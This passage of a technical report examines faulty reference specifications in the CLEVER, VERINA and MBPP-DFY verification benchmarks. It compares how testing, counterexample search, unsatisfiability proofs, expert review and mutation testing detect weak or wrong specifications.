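If a model misses the reference only because it chose a different reading, it might find a match by submitting a specification for each reading. The multiple-specification run tested this on the 105 entries that Claude had not matched under the guided prompt. Only 15 of the run's 290 specifications, on 11 entries, matched the reference.

This success rate understates Claude's performance, because 81 of the 105 entries have a faulty reference or helper function, so no correct specification could have matched. The only two matches on those entries, 67 and 160, were vacuous. Claude matched nine of the other 24 entries, but it had already matched five of them under the simple prompt, so listing readings added only four.

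One obstacle is the number of possible readings. In entry 19, the program must sort a string of number words such as "three one five". Claude's specifications and the reference differ in how they split the string, which inputs they permit and how they compare the words in the input and output. If each choice has two defensible options, there are eight possible specifications, and only the one that matches the reference can be proved equivalent to it. In entry 32, the tolerance could be any small number, so no list of readings could be complete.

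Other models found some of the missing readings. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together matched three sound references that Claude did not match in any run. At least one of the three is on the list of 13 mismatches, because Claude failed to match only two entries outside that list.

The count of 13 is also lower because Claude made repeated attempts. In the guided run alone, Claude wrote a specification that it judged valid but could not match to the reference on 20 of the 80 entries with no known fault in the reference or helper function, and in the simple run it did so on 12. A model that gets one attempt per problem, as in an ordinary evaluation, may therefore lose credit for more mismatches than the final count suggests.

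### May a benchmark choose one reading?

One view is that a reference specification may settle questions that the ordinary-language description leaves open, because a formal specification has to. Understanding a request includes guessing what its author probably meant. A programmer who returns filtered results in random order has missed part of the request, even if nothing in it prohibited this. A benchmark could reasonably test whether models follow such conventions. Every model is graded against the same references, so the comparison between them might still be fair.

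The opposing view is that a benchmark should not penalize a reading that it never excluded. Sosso and colleagues argue that equivalence scoring "presumes that the reference formalizes the only defensible reading of the prose". When this is false, a rejection doesn't show that the model misunderstood the task. Thakur and colleagues write in their announcement of CLEVER that the model has to match a "hidden reference specification". The model therefore cannot tell which reading the author chose. In their paper, they also criticize earlier benchmarks for specifications that "tend not to capture the full (natural-language) intent" behind a program. That criticism assumes that the description determines what a specification should require.

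For CLEVER, the second view is more convincing. A convention can justify a reference only if the author followed it, and CLEVER's references treat unusual inputs inconsistently. Entry 11 asks for the XOR of two strings of 0s and 1s, and its reference allows any output if the strings contain other characters. Entry 17's reference requires a zero for every unknown note, so a model that learned the convention from one entry would get the other wrong.

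General advice didn't eliminate the mismatches between the models' specifications and the references either. Sosso and colleagues used a guided prompt that gave the models advice drawn from Claude's first run without revealing the references. Matches rose from 49 to 56 for GPT-5.4 and from 34 to 42 for Kimi, but fell from 59 to 56 for Claude.

In entries 29 and 30, convention is even evidence against the references. Programmers usually expect a filter to keep the order, but Claude lost credit for requiring this. Anyone who defends CLEVER's choices by citing common practice would have to call these two references errors.

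Using the same references for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the simple run, Claude's mismatched specifications were stronger than the reference in 15 cases and weaker in one. Kimi's were also mostly stronger (22 stronger, 7 weaker), but GPT-5.4's were mostly weaker (4 stronger, 12 weaker). A weaker reference will therefore tend to suit some models better than others, regardless of how well they understand the task. Any program that meets a specification stronger than the reference also meets the reference, so it's odd to give such a specification no credit.

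The first view does hold for the programming task, where the model is given the reference before it writes the program, so the required reading is clear. Entries 29 and 30 are harmless there because a program that keeps the original order satisfies both references. A benchmark could make specification writing equally fair by stating its chosen reading in the description, but it would then no longer test whether a model can infer that reading.

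## What do testing, counterexample search and human review each find?

The CLEVER audit compared every reference with an independently written specification, which took hundreds of proof attempts. Other researchers have looked for faults in CLEVER and VERINA with less effort. Some test a reference on examples, while others search for a proof that no program can meet it, or for an input on which a supposedly correct program fails. Each method detects some kinds of fault and misses others, so the number of faults reported varies widely even for the same benchmark.

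### Three checks on each test case

Feng and colleagues developed their checks for LeetProof, which writes its own specifications, and then ran them on the references in VERINA and CLEVER. A test case consists of an input and its expected output. For each one, LeetProof generates three statements in Lean:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The input and the expected output together satisfy the postcondition.
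3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for this input.

If the second statement is false, the specification is too strong. If the third is false, it is too weak. (A mistake in the test case can have the same effect.)

LeetProof passes each statement to Plausible, the property-based testing tool that VERINA's evaluator also uses, instead of proving it as Lean would normally require. Plausible tries many values and reports any that make the statement false. If it finds none, LeetProof carries on without a proof. This is safe because the final correctness proof doesn't rely on these statements. Feng and colleagues also tried to prove the test cases formally, a method called symbolic testing that is effective in Dafny, but even simple cases took a lot of effort to prove in Lean.

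Their main example is a LeetCode problem. The program must decide whether an array could have started in ascending order and then been rotated, like [3, 4, 1, 2]. The specification counts "drops", the places where an element is followed by a smaller one, with the first element treated as following the last. A sorted and rotated array has at most one drop. An early draft of the postcondition reads:

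```lean
result = true → rotSortedProp nums
```

Here `rotSortedProp nums` means that the array has at most one drop, or is too short to have any. The test case is the array [1, 2, 3] with the expected output true. The first two checks pass, but the third fails because Plausible finds that the postcondition also accepts false. If the result is false, the assumption before the arrow is false and the implication holds, so a program that always returns false would meet this specification. Replacing → with ↔ fixes the specification.

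The draft's second mistake is that its precondition requires more than one element, although the question also makes sense for shorter arrays. This test case misses the mistake because [1, 2, 3] satisfies the precondition, so the first check passes. Only a test with an empty or one-element array would expose it.

### Searching for a second output

When the output is true or false, LeetProof has only one alternative to the expected output to try. For other types, it first tries random outputs and then makes small changes to the expected one, because wrong outputs that a specification accepts often resemble the right one. It adds small amounts to numbers, reverses the sign of integers, and changes or swaps the components of a pair. In lists and strings, it changes, deletes or inserts elements.

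These changes would expose the toy reference R1, which requires only that the output be an upper bound. For [3, 5, 2], adding 1 to the expected output gives 6, which R1 also accepts. VERINA's original quality check tried only stored incorrect outputs, which may be why some references that are too weak passed.

The third check assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. Feng and colleagues first require, more generally, that the postcondition accept all intended outputs and reject all others. But a test case gives only one intended output, so they treat every other output as wrong. They point out that many algorithmic problems, including typical LeetCode tasks, have only one correct output for each input.

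A check that a specification accepts only one output for each input will reject correct specifications when a problem has several valid outputs. For example, if the task is to find any root of a polynomial, a specification that accepts any of the roots looks too weak. A model that revises its specification to pass the check may add a requirement that isn't in the problem. LeetProof wrote two over-restrictive specifications, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a preference for deterministic specifications, and this check encourages that preference.

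### Results on VERINA

On VERINA, the three checks found 13 defects in nine minutes on a laptop, without a language model. Feng and colleagues found three more by comparing the references with LeetProof's own specifications for 188 of the 189 entries. Aristotle proved 150 of the pairs equivalent, and the researchers read the other 38. The equivalence checks took about eight hours. Of the 16 defective references, 12 have a postcondition that is too weak, and four have one that is incorrect in some other way.

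VERINA's 16 known defects put its known defect rate at 8.5%, compared with about half for CLEVER. Both figures come from comparing nearly every reference with a specification from another source, so the difference is probably real. VERINA's fuller descriptions, separate preconditions and stored test cases may all have helped. But VERINA's developers had already corrected some entries in January 2026, so the original release may have had more than 16 defects.

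VERINA acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16 findings and was still reviewing the last one when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper.

The comparison with VERINA also shows how much the checks miss. Seven of LeetProof's own specifications were faulty or over-restrictive, although a language model had reviewed and approved them, and the checks exposed only two. Three of the other five are plainly wrong because they are too strict in certain edge cases. In one type of mistake, a limit that should apply only to the input is also applied to the output. The checks passed because the expected outputs in the test cases happened to stay within the limit.

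### Results on CLEVER

The same checks flagged 18 entries in CLEVER. The flag on entry 9 concerns the reference program. The other 17 concern specifications, and the CLEVER audit by Sosso and colleagues gives a verdict on each.

| Problem according to Feng and colleagues | Entries | Verdict in the CLEVER audit |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | 7, 24, 27, 44, 49, 68, 69, 79, 84, 88, 89, 156, 161 | Faulty reference |
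| Postcondition too weak | 29, 30 | Mismatch |
| Postcondition too weak | 96 | Sound reference |
| Possibly incorrect specification | 94 | Faulty reference |

Of the 17 flags, 14 are on references that the audit also found faulty. The other three, on entries 29, 30 and 96, may not be false alarms, since GPT-5.4 also marked those entries as faulty during the audit. Entries 29 and 30 are the filtering tasks whose output order is disputed.

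The task in entry 96 is to find the prime numbers below a given number. In the audit, Claude wrote a specification for this entry and proved it equivalent to the reference, so if the reference accepts a second output, Claude's specification does too. Claude saw nothing wrong with that. The verdict that the reference is sound therefore depends on how Claude read the task.

The two studies sometimes flag the same entry for different faults. Feng and colleagues list entries 44, 49 and 89 as too weak. Sosso and colleagues object that no output can satisfy the references for entries 44 and 49 when the base or the modulus is 0, and that the reference for entry 89 shifts letters in the wrong direction. Both descriptions might be right, since a reference can have two faults. A test with a positive modulus can't reveal a fault that appears only when the modulus is 0.

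### Why testing missed most of CLEVER's faults

The checks found 13 of VERINA's 16 known defects but only 14 of CLEVER's 80. They missed even reference specifications that accept wrong answers on ordinary inputs. For example, entry 12 accepts "hello" as the longest string in any non-empty list, and entry 45 accepts any number as the area of a triangle.

The style of CLEVER's references probably explains much of the difference. Many of VERINA's postconditions are easy to evaluate. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, give the example of a VERINA task that asks how many numbers in an array are below a threshold. In simplified form, the postcondition is:

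```lean
result - count = 0 ∧ count - result = 0
```

Here `count` stands for an expression that goes through the array and computes the right answer. Both equations are necessary because subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so the first alone would also accept any result smaller than `count`. Lean can evaluate this postcondition for any candidate output, and only the right one passes. But a model can copy the expression and submit it as its program, which is why Thakur and colleagues avoided such specifications in CLEVER.

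CLEVER's alternatives are harder to test. The reference for entry 34, which asks for the distinct elements of a list in order, contains a condition on every integer x. To show that the reference accepts the empty list, a tool has to confirm this condition for infinitely many integers, which random sampling can't do. Feng and colleagues extended Plausible to handle some of these cases. The extended version tries every value of a variable if it can prove that the variable has a limited range, such as the positions in an array. The condition in entry 34 puts no explicit limit on x.

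Other references depend on more than one output. In entry 23, the length of a string must be one more than the program's result for the string without its first character, so a tool checking one input and output also needs the program's result for the shorter string.

Many of CLEVER's faults appear only on inputs that its tests don't cover, such as empty lists. The published dataset also comments out the Lean tests for many entries. The precautions against copying thus made CLEVER's references harder for machines to test and for people to review.

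### Proving that no program can succeed

For some faults, a proof can replace test cases entirely. Gloeckle and colleagues built WybeCoder, a system in which language models write imperative programs and prove them correct in Lean. They translated VERINA's specifications for this purpose but deliberately left any mistakes in place, so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. In case a task was impossible, the models could instead prove this theorem, where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition:

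> There is an input x such that P(x) holds and, for every output y, Q(x, y) is false.

For CLEVER's entry 49, which requires a positive modulus instead of assuming one, the proof would simply pick a modulus of 0.

A proof that some permitted input has no valid output shows that no program can meet the specification, which a failed attempt to write one can't show. If every permitted input has at least one valid output, some mathematical function meets the specification, although perhaps not one that a computer can calculate.

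The models were not told in advance which specifications were satisfiable. Given up to 32 rounds per attempt, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each proved 12 VERINA specifications unsatisfiable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 11. GPT-5 did so consistently, succeeding in 347 of its 384 attempts on these cases.

This kind of result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the English description, but it doesn't show how to repair the specification. If the description excludes the troublesome input, the author may only need to add a precondition. The method also can't detect a reference specification that is too weak, or one that consistently requires the wrong answer.

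Gloeckle and colleagues corrected unsatisfiable specifications when they translated CLEVER, so their experiment gives no comparable number for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the translations, and people reviewed them.

### Finding an input on which a program fails

Another approach takes a program that is supposed to be correct and searches for a permitted input for which the program's output violates the postcondition. The program determines the output, so the search varies only the input, whereas LeetProof's third check fixes the input and varies the output.

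*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random search of this kind, called quickcheck. The system proves a program correct by breaking the theorem into smaller statements, or lemmas. A model may propose a false lemma, for example that a list is empty and also has a positive length. Such a lemma would imply the theorem but cannot be proved. Quickcheck tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole set if it finds a counterexample to any of them. This avoids a long search for a proof that doesn't exist.

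The same search can refute the original correctness statement. Sosso and colleagues report that it found counterexamples for 10 CLEVER entries. CLEVER supplies few programs, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write them and checked them by hand. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be due to bugs in these programs that the hand check missed, rather than to faulty reference specifications.

Random inputs work best for statements that a computer can evaluate, while a prover can also handle others. In the CLEVER audit, Claude reported the reference specification as at fault in 42 entries while trying to prove its own programs correct. The programs were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

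Harmonic used Aristotle to search for both proofs and disproofs on VERINA. In the company's announcement on the Lean community's forum, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, Shanker (2025) writes that the system proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23 with counterexamples. The reported 96.8% includes both (183 of 189).

Gloeckle and colleagues describe these 23 results as proofs that VERINA's reference programs are incorrect. Shanker's word, "statements", is more accurate because each statement combines a program with a specification, and a counterexample shows only that the two conflict. For the program that returns the most frequent numbers, Harmonic itself gave two different accounts of which part was wrong.

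The results for VERINA can be compared if we assume that both groups used the same release. No program, including the reference program, can meet an unsatisfiable specification, so Aristotle can't have proved any of the 12 statements whose specifications WybeCoder showed to be unsatisfiable. Those 12 must be among the 23 statements that Aristotle disproved and the six it left open, so at least 11 of the 23 disproofs concern other entries. A better program might meet the specifications of those entries as they stand, so the specifications may not be at fault.

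### What each method can detect

The earlier toy references help distinguish the methods. R1 requires only an upper bound on the elements of a list, and no output can satisfy R2 on the empty list. Entry 47 in CLEVER requires the midrange of an even-length list instead of its median. The last column assumes the program is correct.

| Fault | Three checks per test case | Proof that some input has no valid output | Search for an input on which a correct program fails |
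|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak (R1) | Yes, if the search finds a second output | No | No |
| Unsatisfiable (R2) | Only if a test uses the affected input | Yes | Yes, if the search tries the empty list |
| Wrong answer required (entry 47) | Yes, if a test has an even-length list and the right median | No | Yes, if the search finds a list whose median and midrange differ |
| Same misreading in the reference and the tests | No | No | Yes, if the program follows the right reading |

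The method in the last column seems to cover most cases, but it is hard to guarantee that the program is correct. An author who reads the reference specification before writing the program, as the agents did in the CLEVER audit, may repeat its mistake.

Testing and disproof are therefore complementary. LeetProof's third check mainly finds references that are too weak, which account for 12 of the 16 defects in VERINA, while WybeCoder's theorem finds only unsatisfiable references. Both studies report the number 12 for VERINA, but they measure different things.

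### Why the counts are not comparable

The next table lists the counts for both benchmarks. Some counts include faulty programs, and some cover only part of the benchmark. The counts also depend on the release, because the developers of both benchmarks made corrections after the first reports. A paper's date only roughly indicates which release the experiments used, since they took place earlier.

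| Source | Benchmark | Count | What it measures | Release or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanker, for Harmonic | VERINA | 23 | Correctness statements disproved; the program or the specification may be wrong | Announced in December 2025, before the January 2026 update |
| Sosso and colleagues, preliminary study | VERINA | 6 | Entries with a fault in the specification or the program | A build from the time of the study, since partly corrected |
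| Gloeckle and colleagues | VERINA | 12 | Specifications proved unsatisfiable | Paper from April 2026; faults left in place |
| Feng and colleagues, tests only | VERINA | 13 | Defects found with the three checks | Paper from April 2026 |
| Feng and colleagues, tests and Aristotle | VERINA | 16 | Postconditions that are too weak or incorrect | Paper from April 2026 |
| Sosso and colleagues, preliminary study | CLEVER | 17 | Faults in the specification or the program, among 49 entries that have programs | Version 1.4.0 |
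| Li and colleagues | CLEVER | 10 | Correctness statements refuted on random inputs, with programs by GPT-5.2 | Paper from 2026 |
| Feng and colleagues, tests only | CLEVER | 18 | 17 specifications and one program | Paper from April 2026 |
| Sosso and colleagues, main audit | CLEVER | 80 | Reference specifications judged arguably faulty, among all 161 | The researchers' own copy, with the references unchanged |

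The counts for VERINA range from 6 to 23, but they measure different things, so neither their sum nor the largest count should be taken as the best estimate. Harmonic's 23 includes any statement that fails because of the program. It excludes reference specifications that are too weak but that the program satisfies, which make up most of the 16 in LeetProof's list.

The difference between Harmonic's 23 and the preliminary study's six is harder to explain, because both studies used Aristotle and counted faulty programs. Different builds of VERINA may account for part of it. The earlier paper by Sosso, Arora and Spitters also reports 16 wrong entries in the original VERINA. LeetProof's list has the same number, but they may not be the same entries.

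For CLEVER, the main audit covers the most entries and can detect the most kinds of fault. Its count of 80 is much larger than the others mainly because the smaller counts come from tests or from programs that had to fail.

### Expert review and proof on the same problems

None of the automatic methods can establish that a specification matches its English description, so someone has to compare the two. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies tests, proofs and human review to the same problems, which gives some evidence of how much the review adds. The problems come from LeetCode instead of HumanEval, MBPP or APPS, and language models wrote the specifications, so the error rates don't carry over to CLEVER or VERINA. The study still shows which method finds which errors.

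Each AUXSPEC problem has two versions of its postcondition. The declarative version describes the right output without giving a way to compute it. The executable version expresses the same condition in a form that Lean can evaluate on test cases. Suppose the task is to find the integer square root r of a natural number n. The two versions might be:

```
Declarative:  r² ≤ n, and for every m, if m² ≤ n then m ≤ r
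Executable:   r² ≤ n, and n < (r + 1)²
```

Lean can't check the declarative version by trying every m, since there are infinitely many, but checking the executable version takes only a little arithmetic. A separate theorem states that the two versions agree on every permitted input. Once someone has proved this theorem, test results for the executable version also apply to the declarative one.

Wang and colleagues produced 3,037 problems in this format. Every one passed its test cases, which included deliberately incorrect outputs, and passed checks by several language-model judges. The researchers then tried to prove that each problem's two postconditions agree, which exposed errors in 31 problems, about 1%. In 19 of them, the error was in the declarative version, which the tests never run.

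For 35.5% of the problems, Lean could make the declarative postcondition executable automatically, so the two versions agree by construction. The 31 errors were presumably among the other 1,960 or so problems, where the two versions could disagree, which would make the error rate for those problems about 1.6%.

Wang and colleagues also set aside 300 problems as a test set and had experts compare every part of each problem with its description. The review found errors in 21 problems. They then proved all 300 programs correct, which revealed an error in one more problem. In total, 22 problems (7.3%) needed a correction to the specification or another part.

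The count of one extra error covers only what the reviewers had missed, so it is not a fair measure of what proofs can find. Some of the 21 errors might also have blocked a correctness proof. But the agreement theorem can't expose nine of the errors, because both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem.

This can happen in the square-root example if both versions use "<" instead of "≤", so that they describe the largest number whose square is below n. For n = 9, both would require 2 instead of 3. They would still agree on every input, and the theorem would be true. A test with n = 9 would reveal the mistake, but a test with n = 10 would not, because the answer is 3 with either symbol. The experts found the nine real errors by reading, after those errors had passed the tests and the judges.

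The experts reviewed only the test set. If the other 2,737 problems have errors at the same rate, about 200 of them need correction, although the test set may not be representative. The agreement proofs exposed only 31 errors in the whole collection, so the proofs cannot replace reading the description.

Human review is not reliable on its own either. People had reviewed every reference in CLEVER and VERINA but missed many faults. In the CLEVER audit, however, a human reader caught the faulty helper function in entry 160.

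AUXSPEC's reviewers may also have missed errors. The proofs that followed could reveal that a reference was unsatisfiable or conflicted with the program, but not that it was too weak.

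## What is known about the references in Dafny and Verus?

Most of the evidence about faulty references comes from Lean. Among the Dafny collections, researchers have looked closely at MBPP-DFY-153, for which GPT-4 wrote most of the specifications. Two later studies found that some of its references are too weak. For HumanEval and APPS in Dafny and Verus, the evidence consists of small samples and an automatic quality score that doesn't measure correctness.

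### How people graded GPT-4's specifications

In the MBPP-DFY study by Misu and colleagues, two of the researchers read every solution that verified and graded its postcondition as strong, weak or wrong. A strong postcondition allows exactly the intended outputs, a weak one also allows others, and a wrong one describes a different task. The table gives the results for GPT-4 under each of the three prompts.

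| Prompt | Verified solutions with a postcondition | Strong | Weak | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 56 | 34 | 15 | 7 |
| Description, method signature and tests | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Description and worked examples | 114 | 103 | 3 | 8 |

One of the weak postconditions, written by GPT-4 for a task that interleaves three sequences of equal length, requires only that the result be three times as long as the first sequence. For [1], [2] and [3], the right answer is [1, 2, 3], but the specification also accepts [0, 0, 0].

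Where the postcondition was wrong, GPT-4 had based both the specification and the program on the same misreading of the description. The program satisfied the specification, so the verifier accepted it. Only a reader who compared the specification with the description could notice the mistake.

The two authors labelled the solutions independently and then settled their differences. Their kappa was 0.94, higher than any kappa between the AI systems in the CLEVER audit. But they could still agree on a wrong label, especially if they tend to overlook the same details. They also graded only the specifications that models wrote, not the 50 that the researchers wrote themselves. VERINA's 49 problems from MBPP come from those 50, so mistakes in GPT-4's specifications did not reach VERINA.

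### Testing a specification with the verifier

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed an automatic alternative to these labels, called symbolic testing. A Dafny specification can contain statements about infinitely many values, so a computer can't always run it like an ordinary test. Instead, Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts a particular output. Feng and colleagues found this method too laborious in Lean.

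Let φ be the postcondition, i the input of a test and o its expected output. Lahiri defines two measures:

- Correctness: φ(i, o) holds for every test.
- Completeness: the share of altered outputs o′ for which φ(i, o′) does not hold.

A specification that accepts every output is correct by this definition, but its completeness is 0.

Lahiri's main example is MBPP task 2, which asks for the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote two postconditions in Dafny. In logical notation, with a and b for the arrays and i and j for positions in the result, they are:

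```
∀ x, x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
∀ i j, i < j → result[i] ≠ result[j]
```

The first line requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and the second forbids duplicates. Misu and colleagues labelled this specification strong.

The first test uses the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], with the expected output [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool keeps the two postconditions, replaces the program with the assignment `result := [4, 5]`, and adds assumptions that fix the contents of the two arrays. The verifier can then prove both postconditions, so the specification passes the correctness check.

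The tool next replaces [4, 5] with altered outputs. If the assignment is `result := [6]`, the proof fails because 6 isn't in the second array. But with [4] or [5] alone, the proof still succeeds. The specification requires every element of the result to be shared, but it doesn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so even an empty result would satisfy it. Replacing the first → with ↔ fixes the mistake.

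The specification's completeness score is 0.6 because of how the tool alters arrays. For each test, the tool tries up to five different alterations, each of which either drops one element or inserts a random value. A two-element list can lose an element in only two ways, and the specification accepts both shorter lists. It rejects every insertion, because the new value either isn't shared or repeats an element already in the list. If the tool tries both shorter lists and three insertions, the specification rejects three of the five outputs.

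A failed proof doesn't usually show that a statement is false, since the verifier may just need a hint. Lahiri therefore calculates completeness only for specifications that have passed the correctness check on every test. The statements about o and o′ differ in a single concrete value, so he expects a verifier that can prove one to prove the other if it is true. This is plausible, but he calls it a conjecture. If he is wrong in some cases, the tool counts an output as rejected when the specification accepts it, and a weak specification looks stronger than it is.

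### Why not require a single output or a matching reference?

LeetProof's third check looks for any second output that a specification accepts. Lahiri decided against a similar requirement because it would give no credit to a useful but slightly imprecise specification and, like LeetProof's check, would reject correct specifications of tasks with several right answers. In the shared-elements task, for example, both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are right, so even the repaired specification would fail.

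His own alterations avoid this problem because they never reorder a list. On other tasks, an altered output could still be correct. For example, if any divisor of 12 is a valid answer and the test expects 4, adding 2 gives 6, which is also valid, but the specification loses credit for accepting it.

Lahiri also rejected CLEVER's method of comparing specifications with a hidden reference. He considers it too strict because a nearly complete specification gets no more credit than one that accepts everything. He also considers MBPP-DFY unsuitable as an automatic benchmark because a person has to judge each new specification that differs from the existing one.

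### Where the human labels were wrong

Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those labelled "strong" had a completeness score above 0.66, and those labelled "weak" scored below it. For example, in a task to count the substrings whose digits add up to the substring's length, GPT-4's postcondition requires only that the count not be negative. Misu and colleagues had labelled this postcondition weak, and it also got a low score.

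But at least three specifications with the label "strong" are too weak. Besides task 2, Lahiri found tasks 145 and 161:

- Task 145 asks for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [1, 4, 9] the right answer is 8, but the specification also accepts 100.
- Task 161 asks for the elements of one array that don't occur in another. The postcondition excludes elements that don't belong in the result, but it doesn't require the ones that do. For [1, 2, 3] and [2] the right answer is [1, 3], but the specification also accepts the empty list.

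The Dafny specifications for tasks 2 and 161 mistakenly use an implication instead of an equivalence. Two people had read each specification and agreed that it was strong. Sosso and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in some of CLEVER's handwritten references.

Lahiri's method also exposed mistakes in the tests. Task 234 is to compute the volume of a cube, and one test gives 25 as the cube of 5 instead of 125. A correct specification rejects 25 and therefore fails the correctness check. Tasks 240 and 445 have similar copying mistakes. Misu and colleagues had corrected a couple of the tests by the time Lahiri published, but the one in task 445 was still wrong.

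Three mislabelled specifications out of 64 is about 5%, but this is not a reliable estimate for the whole collection. The tool covers only specifications that it can parse and the verifier can handle without much help. Lahiri mentions two obstacles to extending it. Some specifications define a value by recursion, such as the number of true values in an array, and Dafny unfolds such definitions only to a limited depth. Others involve the existence of a number, such as a divisor, so to show that 97 is prime, the verifier has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96. More complicated specifications are therefore less likely to be among the 64, and they may contain more mistakes.

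Task 2's score of 0.6 is also only one rejected output short of the 0.66 threshold. The tool tried five alterations for each of three tests, and the specification rejected nine of the fifteen altered outputs. If the tool had happened to try one more insertion in place of one of the shorter lists, the same weak specification would have scored 10/15, or about 0.67, just above the threshold. A list of the altered outputs that a specification accepts is more useful to a reviewer than the score alone.

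### Altering the program instead of the output

A second method starts from a complete program that Dafny has verified. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that makes a small change to the program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program, called a mutant, still satisfies the specification, the specification may be too weak. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers insert faults into their code to see whether their tests detect them.

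In Task 2, for example, GPT-4's program goes through the first array and adds an element to the result if the second array also contains it. Deleting the `if` block that adds the element leaves a program that always returns the empty list. This mutant still verifies, which points to the same missing requirement that Lahiri found by altering the output.

The tool can make 32 types of change. Amaral and colleagues took 22 from mutation tools for other languages and derived the other ten from fixes programmers made in real Dafny projects. Examples include replacing one variable with another of the same type, deleting a statement, and swapping two neighbouring statements.

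The verifier can reject a mutant, accept it, or run out of time, and some mutants aren't valid Dafny programs. Amaral and colleagues applied the tool to 794 files with about 43,000 lines in total. Of the files, 743 come from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs taken mostly from GitHub and partly from MBPP-DFY. The other 51 come from two industrial projects, an encryption library by Amazon Web Services and a model of the Ethereum virtual machine.

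The tool generated 112,810 mutants, of which 31,515 (28%) survived verification. On average, a file's specifications rejected 79% of its valid mutants. A surviving mutant doesn't always indicate a fault, because it may behave exactly like the original program or change a helper function that has no postcondition of its own. About 13,000 survivors were in methods with a postcondition, and someone had to read these to decide whether they indicated a fault.

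Amaral and colleagues read all 284 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 77 revealed a weak specification, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 remained unclear. At the same speed, reading all such mutants across all files would take about 370 hours.

The 77 mutants came from five weak specifications, each in a different file. One of them covers the insertion method of a binary search tree in a GitHub project. It requires the method to return a valid search tree but doesn't require that tree to contain the new value, so a method that returns the old tree unchanged would satisfy the specification.

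The other four are in MBPP-DFY. The next table lists these together with task 145 from Lahiri's study.

| MBPP task | What the program must return | What the specification leaves out | Found by altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The elements that two arrays share | Every shared element must appear | Outputs and programs |
| 126 | The sum of the common divisors of two numbers | The result must equal the sum | Programs |
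| 145 | The largest difference between two elements | The result must be one of the differences | Outputs |
| 161 | The elements of one array that aren't in another | Every such element must appear | Outputs and programs |
| 249 | The elements that two arrays share | Every shared element must appear | Programs |

In task 126, the postcondition only compares the result with each common divisor. For 10 and 15, the common divisors are 1 and 5, so the right result is their sum, 6, but the specification also accepts 100.

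Misu and colleagues had already reported the weakness in task 126, and they acknowledged the others when Amaral and colleagues contacted them. The weakness in task 249 was a new discovery. Amaral and colleagues credit the earlier discovery of the weaknesses in tasks 2 and 161 to a study by Endres and colleagues, including Lahiri, but Lahiri's own paper also describes both.

MBPP-DFY-153 may contain specifications that Misu and colleagues had already identified as faulty. They report that the collection's 103 specifications by GPT-4 are the ones labeled "strong". But DafnyBench includes task 126, which they had reported as weak, and Lahiri's examples include one task labeled "weak" and another labeled "wrong". Another possible explanation is that both studies also used files from outside the 153. Anyone who uses these files as references should check the labels instead of relying on the description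 of the collection.

### What the mutation results leave out

Five of the 24 files, about a fifth, had a weakness, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 42%. The files also come from different projects, so this share isn't an error rate for MBPP-DFY.

The method can only reveal specifications that are too weak. Every file starts with a program that satisfies its specification, so the sample has no unsatisfiable specifications. If the program and its specification reflect the same misreading, as in GPT-4's eight wrong cases, the specification can reject the mutants and still be wrong.

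Mutation testing can also miss weak postconditions. If a change to the program breaks a loop invariant, the verifier rejects the mutant even if the postcondition would have allowed the new output. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part of the specification, which makes sense for a developer who wants to protect an existing program. But the vericoding suite removes the program and its proof hints from each task, so a model only has to satisfy the precondition and postcondition. The share of rejected mutants can therefore make a benchmark's reference postcondition look stronger than it is.

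The counts for individual tasks also suggest that few surviving mutants may reveal a serious weakness in a specification. Task 2 had only two such mutants, although its specification accepts an empty result for any input, while task 126 had 27.

Amaral and colleagues mention a related tool, IronSpec, which changes the specification instead of the program. If the program still verifies against a stronger specification, the original specification may be missing a requirement. IronSpec found two faults in 14 Dafny methods this way.

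### What the vericoding quality score measures

The vericoding suite contains the largest sets of Dafny and Verus references derived from HumanEval and APPS. For these, Bursuc and colleagues report a quality score, which starts at 100 and falls when a file has certain defects. They count the following:

- Placeholders are functions that return a default value, such as an empty string, where the specification needs a real definition.
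- Missing definitions are Lean definitions that consist only of `sorry`, the keyword for something that the author has yet to supply.
- Ghost-type problems affect Verus. A ghost type, such as the unbounded integer, exists only for verification, so a translation may use it where running code needs a machine type.
- Near-duplicates are entries whose description and specification closely resemble those of another entry.

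Here are the results for the tasks that remained after the filters for compilation, formatting and quality:

| Source and language | Entries | Score | Files with placeholders | Files with missing definitions | Files with ghost-type problems | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Dafny | 162 | 96.3 | 7 | – | – | 13.0% |
| HumanEval, Verus | 161 | 95.9 | 10 | – | 4 | 10.6% |
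| HumanEval, Lean (CLEVER) | 161 | 97.6 | – | – | – | 16.1% |
| APPS test split, Dafny | 677 | 97.7 | 36 | – | – | 0.9% |
| APPS test split, Verus | 536 | 99.4 | 4 | – | – | 2.6% |
| APPS test split, Lean | 676 | 99.6 | – | 3 | – | 0.0% |
| FVAPPS, Lean | 4,006 | 99.3 | – | – | – | 4.5% |

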